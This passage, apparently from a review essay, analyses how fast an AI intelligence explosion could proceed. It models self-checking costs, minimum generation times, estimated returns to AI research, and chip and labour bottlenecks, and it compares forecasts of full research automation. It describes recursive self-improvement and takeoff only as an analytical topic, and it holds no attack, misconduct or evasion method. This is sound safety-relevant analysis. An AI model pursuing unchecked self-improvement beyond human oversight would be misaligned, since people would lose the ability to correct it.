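The argument about priors applies to a single agent, but not to a series of agents. An AI may find by experiment that one kind of network learns faster than another and use that kind for its successor. The successor then has a better prior because of data its parent collected. Benthall's point about data is the strongest of the four, but it limits only closed systems. Benthall also admits that the argument is not decisive.

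### What a self-referential argument would have to show

A self-referential argument could affect the speed of a takeoff if it showed that checking itself takes a system more resources as it becomes more capable. To see how large the effect might be, suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A¹·² per year. Because the exponent is greater than 1, growth accelerates, and each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last. The doubling times add up to five years, when the equation gives infinite capability, called a singularity. No real system would reach that point, but the equation could still describe part of its growth well.

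If the AI has to check every change to itself, and this makes each improvement take A⁰·³ times as much effort, the growth rate becomes A¹·² divided by A⁰·³, which is A⁰·⁹. Each doubling then takes about 7% longer than the last, instead of getting shorter. If the AI spends a constant half of its effort on checking, the growth rate is half of A¹·². The exponent stays the same, and each doubling takes twice as long as it would without checking.

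| Time to reach | No checking | Half of effort spent on checking | Checking cost grows as A⁰·³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 7.8 months | 15.5 months | 8.6 months |
| 1,000 times | 3.7 years | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 4.7 years | 9.4 years | 30 years |
| Infinity | 5 years | 10 years | Never |

The growing checking burden only delays the first doubling by less than a month, but later it slows growth far more than the constant share does. A checking burden removes the acceleration if its exponent is at least the growth exponent minus 1, which is 0.2 here. Capability still rises without limit, so this is not a ceiling. Ord notes that diminishing returns can't stop growth altogether in models that use simple powers like these, although more flexible equations do allow a ceiling.

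No theorem in the self-referential arguments establishes an increasing difficulty of this kind. The theorems about gates show that every gate misjudges some candidate, but not that the other candidates become harder to judge. Löb's theorem rules out certain proofs however much effort an AI spends on them. Scrivens's gate must become stricter over time, but this depends on the number of rounds and the total risk that its developers accept, not on how capable the AI is. Yampolskiy suggests that systems become harder to understand faster than they become more intelligent, which would be a difficulty of this kind, but he offers no evidence for the rate.

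AI companies could collect the missing data. For each generation of AI, they would record its capability on outside tests and the work spent checking each improvement they accepted. If that work doubles whenever capability rises tenfold, the exponent is about 0.3. The companies would also need the same figures for AIs that check unrelated systems of similar size, to separate the effect of self-reference from that of complexity.

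A short record would not settle the matter. Over one doubling of capability, an exponent of 0.3 raises the cost by 23% and an exponent of 0.1 raises it by 7%, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. The exponents also depend on the scale used to measure capability. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so their strength has grown exponentially. The companies would have to use one capability scale for both growth and cost.

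### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish building a successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls this building time the "generation time". It can be months for a newly trained model and years for a new kind of chip.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount of capability. Suppose a generation with capability A produces one with capability A + A². Starting from 1, capability then goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This growth is extremely fast, but capability is still finite at every date. In the corresponding continuous equation, where capability grows at a rate of A², it reaches infinity in finite time.

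Ord proves that growth in steps leads to a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up without limit.

If the generations take 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. Even a gain of one unit per generation then produces a singularity. If they take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gains are. The generation time therefore has to approach zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite.

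Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements, such as changes to the software around a model, take only seconds, but Ord expects these to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

A minimum generation time need not make a takeoff slow. Suppose the first generation takes a year, each generation doubles capability, and each takes half as long as the one before. Capability passes 1,000 times the starting level just before the singularity at the end of the second year. If no generation can take less than a month, there is no singularity, but capability still passes that level after 28.5 months. With a minimum of three months, capability passes it after 42 months.

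Self-checking could also affect the speed of a takeoff. If the checks on each new generation take a fixed amount of time that nobody can shorten, the generation time can't fall below that amount. This rules out a singularity, while checks that take a constant share of effort do not. But capability can still grow exponentially once the generation time reaches its minimum.

Ord therefore thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It would accelerate as AI shortened the generation time, then become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off near a ceiling. Researchers could not tell from measurements taken in the accelerating phase what would come next. Even if capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and kept following that pattern,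 there would be no singularity.

Ord warns that progress could be dangerously fast even without this kind of acceleration. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### Estimates of a software intelligence explosion

Many recent estimates concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress through better software while the chip supply stays roughly constant. In 2012, Hutter thought an explosion on fixed hardware was implausible, even with better algorithms. Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests that such an explosion is possible.

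The calculation assumes that AI does all the research. Better software then adds to the research workforce, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones, but further improvements also become harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, measure the balance between these effects. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the larger workforce more than makes up for the added difficulty, and fades if r is below 1.

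Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. On average, these estimates imply that software quality grows at a rate proportional to its current level to the power 1.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

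The effort required for self-checking would have to grow at least as fast as software quality to the power 0.39 to cancel this acceleration. At that minimum rate, each improvement would take about 15 times as much effort once software quality had risen 1,000-fold.

The estimates of r are very uncertain, and the 90% intervals for two of the three areas include values below 1. The estimates rely on data from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some gains that seem to come from better software may have depended on having more chips, in which case the true r is lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, so the true r could be higher.

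The time it takes to produce each new model is also a problem for this calculation. The ninth doubling would take just over two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers could keep to the schedule only if one training run produced several doublings, training became much faster, or they could keep improving a model without retraining it. Chan and colleagues accept that such equations eventually break down, and say nobody has direct evidence of how much slow processes like training would hold progress back.

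Experiments also need chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. If a company with 2,000 human researchers added that many AI researchers without adding computing power for experiments, each would have about one ten-thousandth of the computing power a researcher has today.

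How much a shortage of chips matters depends on how large researchers' experiments need to be. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which implies that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. The shortage matters much less if small experiments can reliably predict what will work in large models, but the available data do not settle whether they can.

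Work that AI cannot speed up would impose another limit. If such work takes up 5% of research time, progress can be at most 20 times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. The limit rises if AI gradually takes over the remaining work, but Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

These bottlenecks come from chips, time and labour, not from self-reference, and AI companies could measure them. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Full automation is still some way off. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

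### When AI might do all the research

Informed observers have disagreed by many years about when AI will be able to do all this work. Chan and colleagues think the possibility of full automation within a few years should be taken seriously, and they mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish" about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term. He noted that AI companies were training their models in many separate skills, such as using a web browser, and argued that this made little sense if the models would soon learn as people do.

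Ege Erdil, who used to help run the research group Epoch AI, expected a much longer wait. In an earlier interview with Patel, he said that AI with general human abilities was about three decades away.

Mathematics avoids most of the bottlenecks in AI research, so AI's rapid progress in mathematics may not support the shorter forecasts. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, and nobody has to train a large model to find out whether a theorem is true. If AI research depends mainly on small, quick experiments, mathematics is a good guide to how fast it will progress, and full automation within a few years is plausible. A longer wait is more likely if AI research depends on training runs that take months and use most of a company's chips.
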